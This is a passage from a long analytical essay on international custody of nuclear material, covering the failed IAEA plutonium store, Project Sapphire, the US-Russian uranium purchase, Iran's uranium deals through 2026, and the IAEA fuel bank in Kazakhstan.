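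This explains the 1982 split better than the final result. Apart from India, few developing countries had any prospect of separating much plutonium. The countries that had plutonium could have set up a store among themselves, as the Agency's staff had suggested in 1977, and invited the others to join later.

American consent rights complicated matters further. Nearly all American nuclear agreements already required customers to get American consent before reprocessing fuel from the United States. A 1978 law extended this requirement to material produced with American equipment, and the government began examining requests case by case. A depositor might therefore have needed permission from both the United States and the Agency. Switzerland was having trouble getting American consent in 1980, and international storage could have been worthwhile for it if the United States had accepted the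 Agency's approval in place of its own.

The countries of Euratom would have gained much less from that bargain. Their 1958 agreement with the United States did not require consent for reprocessing, and they refused to renegotiate it. Fischer notes that successive presidents waived the new requirement for them every year until the agreement expired in 1995. The United States would have had to exchange its veto for a share in a collective decision. It had declined much the same exchange in the 1950s, when it chose to supply uranium directly to its customers.

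Owners were also reluctant because they thought plutonium was valuable. The evaluation that Carter launched had predicted rapid nuclear growth, scarce uranium and early breeders. On those assumptions, giving up control of plutonium meant giving up part of a country's future electricity supply. All three predictions were wrong. By 2018, according to the James Martin Center, MOX cost around $22,500 a kilogram. Low-enriched uranium would have cost about $7,000 a kilogram even if the uranium came from seawater, almost four times its actual price.

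If owners had known this in 1982, they might have been glad to let the Agency take their plutonium. But the slump in nuclear power that made plutonium a poor investment also made storage seem less urgent. Fewer reactors meant fewer reprocessing plants, and fears of a worldwide plutonium trade faded. British and French companies had also signed large contracts in 1978 and 1979 to reprocess other countries' fuel, so their customers had less reason to build their own plants.

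After the experts reported, the Director General asked the Board for approval to continue the study and did not get it. According to the James Martin Center, this was because the countries with civil plutonium saw no need for anyone else to be involved. European governments, among others, had argued that safeguards and their own guards were enough. This indifference was probably the main cause. The disputes over release and discrimination were serious, but governments that badly wanted a store would have had reason to keep negotiating or to start with a small group.

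The United States, the Agency's largest contributor, was absent when the report arrived. It had walked out of the Agency's General Conference in September 1982 in a dispute over Israel's credentials, and it stayed away until February 1983. Its absence probably made little difference, because the idea still made no progress after it returned, although Turrentine was looking for ways to keep the idea alive in 1983.

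### Publishing the numbers instead

The owners became more interested after the Cold War. Disarmament was about to release plutonium from warheads, and civil stocks were growing. Japan in particular worried that other countries would suspect its intentions. In 1992 it began sponsoring informal talks in Vienna among nine countries: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Japan.

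The United States wanted more than the other countries would accept. Berkhout reports that it proposed including highly enriched uranium, but the Europeans and Russians objected that the uranium was a valuable commodity and that stock figures were commercially confidential. The United States also proposed a timetable for reducing civil plutonium. The other countries expected to have large and growing stocks for years, and they rejected that too.

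The result was the Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium, which the IAEA published in 1998 as document INFCIRC/549. Each of the nine governments declares that it follows the guidelines, and each publishes its holdings of separated plutonium every year. Under the guidelines, a government should consider how and when a recipient will use plutonium before exporting it. Governments should also balance supply and demand "as soon as practical", while allowing for "reasonable working stocks".

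The guidelines do not define a reasonable working stock, so the dispute over what counts as excess remains open. They are voluntary, and nobody checks whether governments follow them. The annual figures do not show the isotopic composition of the plutonium. The guidelines are a weaker form of control than the looser scheme of 1982, because countries report their plutonium without depositing any of it.

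They have not stopped stocks from growing. Berkhout put the world's surplus of separated civil plutonium at about 150 tonnes in 1997. At the end of 2016 the total was roughly 280 tonnes, not counting American plutonium from the weapons programme. The James Martin Center gives these figures for the end of 2016, in tonnes:

| Country | Held in the country | Of which foreign-owned | Own plutonium held abroad |
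|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 133.5 | 23.2 | – |
| France | 81.7 | 16.3 | – |
| Russia | 57.2 | – | – |
| United States (former weapons material) | 49.4 | – | – |
| Japan | 9.9 | – | 37.1 |
| Germany | 0.5 | – | 1.5 (estimate) |
| India | 0.4 (estimate) | – | – |
| Others | – | – | 1.2 (estimate) |
| Total | 332.6 | 39.5 | 39.8 |

The total of 332.6 tonnes is more than 41,000 significant quantities. The two figures for plutonium outside its owner's country differ slightly because of rounding and small amounts elsewhere. India also kept about 6 tonnes of power-reactor plutonium outside safeguards, which it could use for civil or military purposes.

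Some of these stocks grew because countries' plans to use their plutonium went wrong. France is the only country in the table with a plant making MOX for ordinary reactors, but an estimated 10 to 20% of the plant's output failed commercial specifications. France's domestic stock rose by more than a tonne a year for two decades. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and by 2018 only four were using MOX. Britain had neither a working MOX plant nor enough suitable reactors. Its stockpile later reached 140 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *What to do with the UK's civil plutonium?*, which describes proposals ranging from using it as reactor fuel to burying it as waste.

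The table also shows foreign custody that grew out of commercial contracts. Nearly four-fifths of Japan's plutonium was in other countries, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel and kept the plutonium until Japan could use it. This keeps the material out of Japan's immediate reach, as an international store would. But individual governments and their companies hold it, and no international body has a say in when it returns to Japan.

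### Later proposals

In the 1990s several Japanese proposals for a regional nuclear body, usually called "Asiatom", revived the idea of cooperation. Berkhout found little agreement among them. Japan wanted its neighbours to accept its plutonium programme as legitimate, but South Korea and Taiwan had little reason to do so because American pressure had kept them from having their own.

In 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, suggested a broader restriction, under which countries would process separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium for civil use only in facilities under multinational control. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a 2004 staff paper, warned that the right to peaceful nuclear technology was part of the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that trying to change the bargain could endanger the treaty.

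The 2005 expert report examined ways to avoid creating a surplus. A multinational plant would reprocess fuel only when a reactor was ready for the plutonium, turn the plutonium into MOX on the same site, and deliver the fuel just before the operator needed it. Under this arrangement, the delay to Arden's breeder would only have delayed reprocessing. The arrangement would not have dealt with the hundreds of tonnes of plutonium that countries had already separated.

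The James Martin Center suggested in 2018 that Britain and France could turn over to an international scheme the plutonium they store for themselves and their customers. This would be fairly easy to arrange, since the plutonium could stay where it was. The benefit would be modest, though, because both countries already have nuclear weapons and the foreign owners don't physically hold their plutonium. Mainly, an international body would gain a say in returning plutonium to its owners.

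A working group at Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2019) returned to the idea of 1978. It noted that Japan had 47 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2017, the largest stock of any country without nuclear weapons, and wanted to make the country's plans more credible abroad. The group proposed placing "excess" plutonium in IAEA custody and strengthening the 1998 guidelines. Its chairman, Tatsujiro Suzuki, had already joined Masa Takubo in criticising Japan's new plutonium policy for not specifying the minimum stock the country needed, a figure that a deposit scheme would also require. None of these proposals has led to an international plutonium store.

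## When have states given up nuclear material they already held?

Several governments have given up nuclear material they already held, though none has deposited its plutonium in an international store. They usually handed the material to another government under a deal made for that one stock, and the IAEA never became its owner. Two of the agreements below, the Trilateral Initiative and the Tehran Declaration, never took effect.

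| Agreement | Material | Who takes possession | Who has title | What the giver gets | Can the giver get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sapphire, 1994 | About 600 kg of HEU | United States | United States | Money and aid, reportedly about $25 million | No |
| US-Russian purchase, 1993–2013 | 500 tonnes of HEU, diluted to LEU | American buyer, after dilution in Russia | American buyer | About $17 billion | No |
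| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | No fixed amount | Nobody new; it stays in national stores | Russia and the United States | Credit for disarming | Not for weapons |
| Tehran Declaration, 2010 | 1,200 kg of LEU | Turkey | Iran | 120 kg of research-reactor fuel | Yes, if the other side defaults |
| Iran's shipment, 2015 | About 11 tonnes of LEU | Russia | Russia | Natural uranium and relief from sanctions | No, but it can enrich more |

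### Kazakhstan's leftover submarine fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 600 kg of HEU at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. The uranium came from an abandoned project to make submarine fuel. Most of it was about 90% uranium-235, so it amounted to more than 20 significant quantities. The plant had poor security, and American officials feared that Iran or another government might try to buy the material.

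Kazakhstan told the United States about the uranium in 1993. In October 1994 an American team of about thirty people arrived in secret and spent several weeks repacking it into 448 drums. Military cargo planes flew it out in November, and it went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The United States later had it diluted for use in power reactors.

Kazakhstan had very little use for the uranium it gave up. It had no enrichment plant and no reactor that needed the material, and guarding it properly would have been expensive. Kazakhstan had also just joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, and it wanted American investment. Russia, which might have claimed the uranium, did not object.

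South Africa was less willing. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and put their HEU under IAEA safeguards, but it has kept roughly 220 kg and has turned down American requests to dilute it or hand it over. It says it can use the uranium to make medical isotopes. A government that has renounced the bomb may still want to keep the material, especially when the country asking for it has kept its own weapons.

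### Russian warheads in American reactors

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy the uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons HEU over twenty years. At 90% enrichment, that HEU would contain 450 tonnes of uranium-235, or 18,000 significant quantities. This is ninety times the uranium-235 that the United States pledged to the IAEA in the 1950s, excluding matching contributions. Officials often said the deal eliminated 20,000 warheads, a figure that assumes 25 kg of HEU in each.

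Russia diluted the weapons uranium before exporting it. Workers cut the metal weapon parts into shavings, burned the shavings to oxide, purified the oxide and converted it to uranium hexafluoride gas. They then mixed this gas with a much larger stream of uranium enriched to about 1.5%. The result was ordinary reactor fuel material, which a Russian state company shipped to USEC, an American enrichment company.

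American monitors could follow the uranium from the shavings onwards, and their instruments measured its flow and enrichment in the pipes. The monitors did not see the weapon parts, so they could not prove that a particular batch came from a warhead. This mattered little to the United States, because uranium enriched to 90% is dangerous wherever it comes from.

USEC took title to the LEU on delivery, but USEC and Russia argued for years about what the payment covered. American power companies already supplied USEC with natural uranium, so USEC wanted to pay Russia only for the enrichment. Under a 1999 settlement, Russia got back an equal quantity of natural uranium, which it could keep or sell.

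The money, about $17 billion in all, was a strong incentive. Russia's nuclear industry could hardly pay its workers in the 1990s, and the country had far more HEU than its shrinking arsenal needed. Russia also received the money in instalments, so if the United States had stopped paying, Russia would have lost one delivery and kept the rest of its uranium.

Russia could not recover uranium that American reactors had burned, but it kept several hundred tonnes of other HEU, its weapons and its enrichment plants. The purchase had the same limitation as Eisenhower's bank, since it did not establish how much Russia had left. The United States accepted this because it mainly wanted less bomb material in a poor and disorderly country. A buyer trying to disarm Russia completely would have needed much more information.

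### Inspecting a sealed container

Surplus plutonium was harder to sell because MOX fuel was expensive, and in the early 1990s it seemed likely to need long-term storage. Shea (1993), in *On the Application of IAEA Safeguards to Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium*, expected disarmament to release hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and HEU by the end of the century. He thought building the plants to dispose of this material might take 25 years or more.

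The countries with nuclear weapons had no specific duty to put their surplus plutonium and highly enriched uranium under international control. They had voluntary safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but Shea, an IAEA official, pointed out that the terms for withdrawing material from safeguards did not suit arms control. He suggested an international store for the material, which would restrict how a state could use it afterwards. Inspection costs would depend more on the number of stores than on the amount of material in them.

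In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, and Shea led the IAEA's part. Each government would have kept title to its surplus material and held it in its own stores, but could not have taken submitted material back for weapons. The IAEA would have checked that each container held what the government declared and that the container stayed in the store.

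Inspection was difficult because the shape, mass and composition of a weapon part are secret. A government could melt the parts down first, but that would delay inspection by years. In 1993 Shea had suggested inspecting sealed containers and using only inspectors from countries that already had nuclear weapons. The experts of the Trilateral Initiative later designed equipment that would let any inspector check a container without learning the secrets.

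An operator would put the closed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors measured its gamma rays and neutrons. A computer would use these measurements to determine whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. It would then show a green light for each test the container passed and a red light for each it failed. Shielding and electronics, together called an information barrier, would keep the inspector from seeing the measurements.

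This meant that the inspector had to trust the machine. The host country might rig it to show green if it built the machine itself, or fear that it was secretly recording data if the IAEA built it. One remedy is to make several identical machines and let the inspector choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart.

In 2002 the three parties declared the technical work complete, but neither government signed an agreement to use it. The officials who had started the project had left office, and their successors had other priorities. Nobody was offering payment either, so Russia would have had to admit inspectors to a sensitive site and give up the right to reuse its plutonium, with little in return except credit for disarming. That probably largely explains why it sold 500 tonnes of uranium but submitted no plutonium to the IAEA under this scheme.

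### A swap through Turkey

In 2009 Iran was running out of fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The reactor needed uranium enriched to just under 20%, but Iran then enriched only to about 3.5%. The IAEA proposed that Iran send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium (LEU) to Russia for further enrichment, after which France would make it into fuel. Iran would get its fuel, and other countries would get most of Iran's LEU out of Iran. The 1,200 kg would have been enough for about one bomb if enriched further.

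Iran worried that it would hand over the uranium and never receive the fuel. It had some reason to worry, because it had invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s that never supplied it with any uranium, and the United States had stopped fuelling the Tehran reactor after the 1979 revolution. Iran wanted to exchange the uranium for the fuel simultaneously, on its own territory.

Brazil and Turkey worked out a compromise, which they and Iran announced on 17 May 2010 as the Tehran Declaration. Iran would deposit the 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium in Turkey, where it would remain Iranian property and both Iran and the IAEA could post observers. The United States, Russia and France would have a year to deliver 120 kg of fuel. If they didn't, Turkey would return the uranium at Iran's request.

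This agreement came the closest of all of them to custody with national title, and it had the clear release rule that the plutonium experts of 1982 never managed to write. Turkey would have needed to know only whether the fuel had arrived, without having to judge Iran's intentions.

The United States rejected the declaration and pursued new sanctions, which the Security Council adopted on 9 June. Brazil and Turkey voted against them. Brazil was especially annoyed because President Obama had written to its president in April in favour of holding the uranium in Turkey.

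But by May, removing the same 1,200 kg would have achieved less for the United States than in October. The amount had fallen from about three-quarters of Iran's LEU to about half, so Iran would have kept enough for a bomb after further enrichment. Iran had also started enriching to 20% itself and said it would continue. The United States might still have done well to accept, since a working deposit could have led to larger ones. The custody terms seem sound, and the negotiators' main mistake was to fix a quantity while Iran's stock kept growing.

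### A shipload to Russia

The July 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's stockpile for fifteen years to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%. Iran had to dilute or export the rest. On 28 December 2015, a ship left Iran for Russia with about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

Russia became the owner of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. Kazakhstan supplied some of the natural uranium, which Norway paid for. Iran's more important gain came in January 2016, when the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted many of their sanctions.

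Iran could not demand the uranium back, but it kept about 5,000 working centrifuges. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored the sanctions that the United States had lifted in return. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year and started enriching to 60% in 2021. The export had kept Iran's stockpile down for a few years, but the IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had almost 10 tonnes of enriched uranium of all grades, nearly as much as it had shipped away.

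### Iran's 60% uranium

The most dangerous part of the new stock was the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The IAEA's estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attack, and the Agency still could not update it in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

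Iranian officials have suggested that the uranium is intact but out of inspectors' reach. In November, the lawmaker Esmail Kowsari said the bombing had not damaged it, while Esmail Baghaei, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, said the IAEA had no protocol for inspecting bombed sites (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). Iran has also made the uranium harder to reach by collapsing tunnels and mining access points, according to a CNN report cited in Crissy's *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (2026). American intelligence sources thought this might help Iran claim that it could not get at the material.

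Diplomats had come close to an agreement on Iran's uranium before the second war. On 27 February 2026 Oman's foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, who was mediating, said on American television that there was agreement to dilute the uranium "to the lowest level possible" and turn it into fuel. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. This account comes from DeCamp (2026), *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*, in Antiwar.com, which opposes the war. Al-Busaidi was giving his own view of the talks, so it is uncertain how firm the agreement was.

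The American government wanted the uranium out of Iran. In May, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Grossi, the IAEA's head, that his country was open to keeping the stock if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Kazakhstan already hosts the IAEA's LEU Bank and has good relations with all the main parties. It had also once given up weapons-grade uranium of its own, which it let the United States fly out of the country, according to Chapple's *Project Sapphire*.

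Kazakhstan's Foreign Ministry was more cautious on 1 June, offering "technical assistance" only if all the parties first reached the necessary international agreements, according to *Rezerva e uraniumit e Iranit mund ta vendosë Kazakistanin në qendër* (2026), an Albanian version of an RFE/RL story. Kazakhstan has not said who would own the uranium or when it would return the material. It would also presumably need to store the uranium separately or dilute it first, because the IAEA's bank is for low-enriched uranium.

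On 17 June the American government released a memorandum with Iran that no longer required the removal of Iran's enriched uranium. The two countries would agree on how to deal with it, at minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Trump now played down the uranium, saying "It's not very valuable stuff." The memorandum also promised Iran an end to sanctions and a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction, according to the text in Gulf News' *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). Global Times' *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) reports that Iran's published version has the same terms for the uranium and that both presidents signed digitally.

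The memorandum did not settle which government would act first. The uranium was to follow the same schedule as the lifting of sanctions, and the two governments still had to negotiate that schedule. Iran would have received waivers for its oil exports immediately while keeping its nuclear programme as it was, but the United States could have stopped issuing the waivers at any time.

The U.S.-Iran memorandum gave the two sides sixty days to reach a final deal. American strikes resumed on 7 July, and each side accused the other of breaking the memorandum first (New Vision, *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?*, 2026). The memorandum expired on 17 August. According to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026), neither side announced an extension, but The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline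 expires* cites a Saudi report that they had agreed to prolong the ceasefire.

### Why Iran is keeping it

By November Iran had told Russia, often mentioned as a destination for its enriched uranium, that it would not send any abroad. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the uranium a national asset, according to APA's *Tehran informs Moscow of decision to keep enriched uranium in Iran* (2026). He also said Iran planned to use it to fuel nuclear ships and submarines it is designing, according to *Иран не согласится на вывоз обогащенного урана за рубеж* (Церковный, 2026), a report in the Russian magazine Profil.

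Submarines can run on HEU, but Iran has no nuclear submarine, and designing and building one would take many years. Iran could still use a submarine programme as a legal argument for keeping the uranium and limiting what inspectors see. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as naval fuel, after making arrangements with the Agency.

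Iran's experience is a better argument for keeping nuclear material. Iran exported its stock in 2015, and the United States left the deal less than three years later. In February 2026 Iran was apparently willing to dilute its uranium, and the United States and Israel attacked the day after the mediator said so. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told RFE/RL that the main obstacle is a lack of trust rather than logistics. The uranium is also one of Iran's few sources of leverage, so giving it up first would leave Iran with less to bargain with when it asks the United States to end the naval blockade, release its frozen money and lift sanctions.

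The countries asking for the uranium also have strong reasons. Enriching 60% uranium into enough weapon-grade material for a bomb takes only days, and Iran has no power reactor that uses 60% uranium. In June the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran account for the uranium and admit inspectors, but did not refer the matter to the Security Council, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). In September Grossi called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern", The Jerusalem Post reported. Leaving the uranium in place also gives Israel and the United States a reason to attack again, so keeping it may not make Iran safer.

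### Removal, dilution or custody abroad

Iran and the United States could still agree on any of three arrangements. They divide the risks differently.

| | Removal, with title | Dilution in Iran | Custody abroad, with Iranian title |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gains | The uranium is out of Iran for good | A bomb takes months longer | The uranium is out of Iran while the host holds it |
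| What Iran keeps | Only what it receives in exchange | The uranium, as LEU | Ownership and perhaps a right of return |
| What would undo it | The new owner sending it back | Iran enriching it again | The host releasing it |
| Whom Iran must trust | The United States to keep paying | The United States to keep paying | The United States and the host |
| Whom the United States must trust | The new owner | Inspectors to notice enrichment | The host to refuse an improper request |

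Removing the uranium gives the United States the most and leaves Iran with the least if the deal collapses. Kazakhstan could accept such terms in 1994 because it did not want its uranium and had good relations with the buyer. Iran's position is nearly the opposite. Payment in advance might help, but a large advance would be hard to defend in Washington. Iran would also want protection from attack, which no government can provide in advance.

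Dilution lets Iran say that nothing has left the country. Mixing the 440.9 kg with about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium would produce 6.2 tonnes enriched to 4.95%, suitable for power reactors. A small enrichment plant would then need about four months to make enough material for a first bomb. Diluting the stock to the natural level would raise this to fourteen months, but would require about 57 tonnes of depleted uranium. Al-Busaidi called the resulting fuel "irreversible", but Iran could convert unused fuel back to gas and enrich it again if it still had working centrifuges.

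Custody abroad is attractive when both sides think the deal might fail, but the release rule has to cover that failure. Under the 2010 terms, Iran would have got its LEU back if the fuel had not arrived. The same rule for uranium enriched to 60% would return enough for ten bombs to Iran just as relations broke down, so the United States would probably refuse it. If Kazakhstan could decline to return the uranium, Iran would own it in name only. Diluting it in Kazakhstan would make returning it less dangerous, but Iran would still have to send it abroad first.

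Dilution in Iran therefore looks like the most realistic of the three. Iran offered it before the war, and the United States accepted it as a minimum in June. The two governments could also proceed in instalments, as Russia and the United States did. Iran might dilute 44 kg at a time, about one significant quantity, and receive part of its frozen money after each batch. Sanctions relief would be a weaker incentive, because the United States can restore sanctions in a day, while Iran would need months to undo the dilution.

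Inspectors must find and measure Iran's uranium before any of this can start. The United States could buy 500 tonnes from Russia without knowing how much remained, because Russia was going to keep its nuclear weapons anyway. In Iran's case, a shortfall of 42 kg, less than a tenth of its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, would be enough for a bomb. After more than a year without inspection, Iran might find it hard to prove that it had handed over everything, even if it had.

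## How does the fuel bank in Kazakhstan work, and has it worked?

The plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk that gave up its highly enriched uranium in 1994 now stores the IAEA's Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) Bank, the Agency's only reserve of material for reactor fuel. The IAEA bought this uranium with donated money, so no government had to surrender it. The Agency will sell it to a member country whose normal supplies have failed. The donors hoped that a country sure of getting fuel would have less reason to build an enrichment plant.

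They worried about enrichment because a plant that serves even one power reactor is very large by the standards of a weapons programme. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs 30 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.95% each year. Making that from natural uranium takes about 235,000 separative work units, and the same amount of work could produce about 40 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. A country with one or two reactors would usually save money by buying enriched uranium abroad. Its best civilian argument for its own plant is that foreign suppliers might refuse to sell, and a guaranteed reserve would weaken that argument.

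### Proposals from 2003 to 2010

In 2003 inspectors confirmed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran's government argued that it could not rely on foreigners for fuel. ElBaradei made his proposal for multinational control of enrichment and reprocessing that autumn, and then asked an expert group to study the options. The IAEA published the group's report in February 2005 as INFCIRC/640. It described five approaches, from the mildest to the most ambitious:

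1. strengthen the existing market through long-term contracts and government backing
2. add international guarantees of supply, with the IAEA perhaps running a fuel bank
3. persuade countries to turn their national plants into multinational ones
4. build new plants under joint ownership
5. move towards a fuel cycle with much stronger multilateral control everywhere

For the next five years, governments worked mostly on market back-ups and supply guarantees, which did not restrict national plants. ElBaradei gave the Board a framework for these in June 2007. IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), which contains a later British proposal, summarises the framework as three layers of protection. A country would normally buy on the market. If a political dispute interrupted its supply, other enrichment companies would supply it instead, under promises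 backed by their governments. If those promises also failed, the country could turn to a reserve under IAEA control.

Some of the early proposals were conditional on countries not enriching uranium themselves. In February 2004 President Bush called on exporters to refuse enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a working plant. In 2006 six supplier governments, including the United States and Russia, offered a fuel supply guarantee to countries that chose not to enrich. Many governments without enrichment plants concluded that the suppliers wanted them to give up their legal right to enrich in exchange for a promise of fuel.

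### A private pledge

The first money for a stock of uranium came from outside government. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation working to reduce nuclear dangers, pledged $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. NTI would pay only if IAEA members contributed another $100 million and the Board approved the plan. It set a two-year deadline, then extended it by a year three times, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

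Governments raised the money faster than they reached agreement. The United States promised almost $50 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each and Norway $5 million, according to AsiaNews (2015). Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 completed the match. Counting NTI's share, about two-thirds of the money was American, which did little to reassure countries that already suspected the United States of planning to restrict their industries.

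That June, the Board was not yet ready to approve anything. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, noted in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that the Director General was asking the Board only to "take note" of his reports on the bank and on a similar Russian reserve. Goldschmidt thought both ideas were well-intentioned.

### The right to enrich

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many developing countries take this to include enrichment. They feared that a fuel bank would become a reason to deny them that right. Suppliers might say that a country with access to the bank didn't need its own enrichment plant, and might treat any country that built one with suspicion.

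The argument extended to wording. According to Horner, some members objected to any attempt to discourage a technology because of its "alleged sensitivity". The IAEA's staff replied that the Board had long classed enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive when deciding on technical aid. Corey Hinderstein, an NTI vice president, thought such discussions at the IAEA had sometimes "separated themselves from reality". She said that building an enrichment plant doesn't prove bad intentions, but that a later government could misuse the plant.

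The final design dropped the condition that had drawn the objection, so a country could use the bank without giving up enrichment, now or later. Under the IAEA's plan for the bank, dated 26 November 2010, members' rights, including the right to build or expand their own plants, "shall remain intact". The bank would also take no money from the Agency's regular budget, so it would not compete for funds with the technical aid that developing countries valued.

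On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent. According to Horner's record of the two votes, none of the eight members that had voted against the Russian reserve a year earlier voted for the bank. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board by then, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan stayed away. The larger majority came mainly from new members, along with India and Kenya, which had abstained on the Russian plan.

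The American government had also lobbied harder the second time. Some countries had reportedly opposed the Russian reserve because they felt rushed, and NTI and its allies spent months explaining the bank before the vote. Moving from opposition to abstention is a real concession in diplomacy. Still, the plan won the least support among the governments most interested in enrichment. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had enrichment plants, and South Africa had once run one.

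India voted in favour of the bank although it could not use it, because only some of its reactors were under safeguards. It said it would like to take part as a supplier. An American official told Horner that the bank's stock would be too small for India anyway, and that the bank was meant for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out".

The Board guaranteed the right to enrich, which removed the only part of the bargain that anyone could have enforced. The bank could still make enrichment less attractive, but a country that used the bank would only have to pay for the uranium and use it responsibly. The stricter version would almost certainly have lost the vote, so I would not call this a drafting failure.

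### Nine years to fill a store

Only Kazakhstan had shown interest in hosting the bank, and it made a formal offer in July 2011. Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of natural uranium, and its Ulba plant had handled enriched uranium for decades. The IAEA and Kazakhstan took four years to negotiate the terms. In June 2015 the IAEA Board approved the host agreement and a separate agreement that let the uranium cross Russia. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement on 27 August. A technical agreement and a contract with the Ulba plant completed the legal framework, according to the IAEA.

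The host agreement took effect in January 2017, and Kazakhstan's president opened the storage facility, which was still empty, that August. In 2018 the Agency bought the uranium by open tender from two companies, Kazatomprom, which is largely owned by the Kazakh state, and France's Orano. The IAEA (2018) explained that it kept the prices secret to avoid disturbing the market. It also made a transit agreement with China.

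Orano's delivery travelled by lorry to a French port, by sea to Russia and then about 4,000 km by rail. It took more than four weeks and arrived on 17 October 2019. Kazatomprom's delivery, Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant, arrived by train on 10 December, thirteen years after NTI's pledge.

### What weighs 90 tonnes

The store holds 60 steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature but which enrichment plants and fuel factories handle as a gas. The host agreement allows enrichment of up to 4.95%, near the top of the range for ordinary power reactors, so a fuel factory can dilute the uranium for a reactor that needs less.

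The bank's stock contains 90 tonnes of uranium, stored as uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA's overview of the bank instead gives the figure as 90 tonnes of hexafluoride, but when the second delivery arrived, the IAEA (2019) gave it as 90 tonnes of LEU, and the delivery figures support this. *The Journeys of the Two Shipments of Low-Enriched Uranium* (IAEA, 2020) lists 48 tonnes in 32 cylinders for the French delivery and 42 tonnes in 28 for the Kazakh one, or 1.5 tonnes per cylinder. A cylinder of this standard type, called a 30B, can hold 2,277 kg of hexafluoride, of which 67.6%, or about 1,540 kg, is uranium. Since the cylinders arrived full, the 1.5 tonnes must be the uranium alone.

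The bank therefore contains about 90 tonnes of uranium in about 133 tonnes of hexafluoride. This also fits the Agency's statement that the stock would fill the core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor once, or refuel it three times. Ninety tonnes of hexafluoride would contain only 61 tonnes of uranium, too little for most cores of that size.

A government with an enrichment plant could turn the whole stock into about 170 significant quantities of HEU, or a single cylinder into nearly three. Kazakhstan has no such plant, which makes it a fairly safe host.

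### Who owns it, who guards it and who pays

The IAEA owns the uranium, but Kazakhstan does most of the work of looking after it. This arrangement appears in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), the law that approved the host agreement.

| | IAEA | Kazakhstan and the Ulba plant |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Owns the uranium and the cylinders | None |
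| Handling | May add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment | Ulba stores, weighs, samples and moves the cylinders |
| Access | The Director General must approve most visits | May enter without approval for regulatory inspections, contracted work and emergencies |
| Security | May send missions to review it | Kazakhstan regulates and guards the site |
| Nuclear accident | Not liable | Ulba is liable as operator, and Kazakhstan is the responsible state |
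| Costs | Uranium, transport and monitoring, plus €1 a year for storage | Storage, electricity, heating and local staff |

Kazakhstan gave up several powers that a government normally has over goods on its territory. Its courts cannot seize the uranium, and its government cannot confiscate it, search it or ban its export. The promise not to ban exports matters most to a customer, because Kazakhstan could otherwise block any sale.

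These are legal protections, and, as with Arden's vault, the Agency has no troops to enforce them. Its monitoring equipment and seals would reveal any unauthorised movement, and a panel of three arbitrators could rule on any resulting dispute.

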